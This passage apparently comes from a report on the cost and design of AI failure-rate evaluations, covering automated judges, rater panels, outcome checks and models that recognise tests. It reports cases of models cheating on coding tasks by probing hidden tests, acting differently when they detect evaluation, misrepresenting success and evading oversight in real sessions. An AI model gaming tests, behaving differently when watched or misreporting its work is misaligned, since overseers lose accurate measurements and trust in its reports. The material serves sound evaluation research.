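When an automated judge is about as accurate as an ordinary reviewer, the reviewer's label can't serve as H. The reference should instead come from a more expensive source that can settle disagreements between the two, such as a specialist with enough time and the right tools, or a panel that discusses each case. Ordinary reviewers then become another cheap source of labels, worth paying for only if those labels help predict the better reference.

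Suppose the reference is an expert who is always right and charges $42 per label, the price given earlier for medical experts. At a 10% failure rate, combining the expert's labels with the running example's five-cent judge costs 47% less than reaching the same precision with the expert alone. Replacing the judge with the $5 reviewers from the start of this section reduces the saving to 33%. Using both saves 55% if the judge and the reviewers err independently, so ordinary review is still worth buying here, although the judge provides most of the saving.

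### Several ratings or more outputs

Suppose the same k people rate all n outputs. The average of their ratings has variance

σ_b²/n + σ_r²/k + σ_w²/(nk),

where σ_b² is the variance between outputs, σ_r² the variance between raters in overall strictness, and σ_w² the remaining scatter in individual ratings. As in the pilot calculations, a fixed number of labels goes furthest with one rating per output, spread over several people.

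But the formula covers only variance. Extra ratings can also reduce bias if the evaluator combines them by majority vote instead of averaging. The table compares four ways to spend $3,000 on reviewers with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate when the true failure rate is 1%. It assumes reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Design | Outputs | Average reported rate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
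| One rating per output | 600 | 2.9% | 2.0 points |
| Three ratings, averaged | 200 | 2.9% | 2.1 points |
| Three ratings, majority vote | 200 | 1.1% | 0.7 points |
| One rating, plus two more for each flagged output | 567 | 1.0% | 0.4 points |

In the last design, an output counts as a failure if at least one of the two extra reviewers agrees with the first. Because people flag fewer than 3% of outputs, the extra ratings cost less than $0.30 per output. The typical error is about the same as with 600 labels from an infallible reviewer.

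Checking only the flagged outputs works well here because false alarms outnumber missed failures by about 20 to 1. At a 10% failure rate, the same design would give an average estimate of 9.0%, slightly further from the truth than the 10.8% from single ratings. Three ratings and a majority vote would give 9.8%. The evaluator should therefore also have a second person read some of the passed outputs.

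None of this helps if all the reviewers make the same mistakes. The reported rate is then 2.9% in every row, and the majority vote has the largest error, 2.2 points, because it covers only 200 outputs. In simulations for *KαLOS finds Consensus*, the gains from adding raters faded after six to eight. When raters split into two groups of similar size with opposing conventions, agreement stayed low even with more raters. More votes can't settle a dispute about what the rule means, so these disputes should go to whoever is responsible for the standard.

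Studies of real ratings differ on how many ratings to collect per item because they have different aims. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used emotion labels to predict how a whole panel would vote on each item. Spreading the labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. When Pandita and colleagues compared models, many ratings per item sometimes worked best, partly because their simulations tracked each rater's habits. On one measure, tracking those habits raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. An evaluator who needs only a failure rate under a fixed standard would gain little from that many ratings per item.

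### Checking outcomes instead of opinions

A program can replace the human reviewer for some failures. It can run the code an agent wrote, or check whether a planted password left the test environment. Such a check often costs less than human review, so the evaluator can run it on every output without splitting the budget. The result also doesn't depend on how convincingly the agent describes its work.

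But agents can exploit flaws in these checks. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that its result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A check that looked only at the final result could count both runs as successes.

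The evaluator can treat an outcome check as another cheap measurement and have people review a random sample of the runs that pass. The reviewers need the full record of the agent's actions, because the final output may look correct even when the run should have failed.

### When a system recognises the test

Accurate labels can still measure the wrong quantity. Suppose a system treats a share a of test cases as tests, and mistakes a share b of real cases for tests. It fails at rate θ_r when it takes a case for a test and at rate θ_u otherwise. If the cases are alike in other ways,

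failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (a − b)(θ_r − θ_u).

The gap is therefore zero if the system can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both. With a at 80%, b at 20%, θ_r at 2% and θ_u at 10%, the test gives a failure rate of 3.6%, while the rate in use is 8.4%. After 15 labels from an infallible reviewer, this gap of 4.8 percentage points is a larger source of error than sampling. Neither more human labels nor a better judge would reduce the gap.

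Current models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant for practical use or for assessment. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts. They then measured the chance that a model scored a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 50% for guessing. It ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each developer's family, the newest model did best.

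Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on recognition, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly. In one comparison, the models also mislabelled an average of 41% to 60% of real transcripts as tests, depending on which model had produced the transcripts, so b can be far from zero.

In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

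### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The effect on behaviour is less clear and can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, both in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests overstated the failure rate. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

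Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the test's true objective and stating a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

peralice found a large change in the more familiar direction. In an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, adding one line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. Because the added line also hinted at what the test measured, the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

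*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that in open models, detecting a test is only loosely related to acting differently because of it, but the paper studied behaviour in depth in only one model.

Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of a test doesn't reliably show whether the test is affecting its behavior. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detected mention of the test from one model's reasoning, a 7% gap remained between how often it used type hints in tests and in real use. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65%.

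Developers with access to a model's internals can check them for signs that the model recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, where internal signals in 43% of audit transcripts suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that the report contains little about how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates the model's safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

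### Paying for realism and monitoring

An evaluator can cheaply estimate part of the effect by running the same cases with and without a line that describes the test, as peralice did. This measures how much the system's behaviour depends on being told about the test, but not how it behaves in real use.

More realistic cases address the gap directly. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. This makes the test harder to distinguish from real use. It also corrects the mix of prompts, since testers may write many requests that users rarely make and miss problems that arise in ordinary use.

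Evaluators outside the company usually can't get such data. OpenAI has examined whether public conversations could be used instead, taking about 100,000 from a collection called WildChat. Five of its models wrote new final replies for these conversations. A judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour so that the researchers could compare the rates with those in real use. One concern is that people now use AI differently from when the conversations took place.

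Replayed conversations can also keep traces of the model that first produced them. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the latest messages with a new model's text, the original model's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. Replaying agent sessions is harder, because the recording no longer applies once the new model takes a different action.

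Monitoring after release measures real use directly. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% and evading oversight in about another 2%. Suppose the running example's judge screened that many sessions for a failure that occurs in 2% of them, and people read every session it flagged. At the example's prices, this would cost about $3,300, compared with $43,000 for people to read every session. Both costs would probably be higher in practice because real sessions are long.

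The evaluator can use monitoring data to measure the gap between test and use. In the earlier example, with failure rates of 3.6% and 8.4%, about 194 human labels each from testing and use would reduce the standard error of the difference to half the gap, at a total cost of $1,940. These results are available only after users have encountered the failures, so a developer can release the system to a small group and compare its failure rate there with the test result before releasing it more widely.
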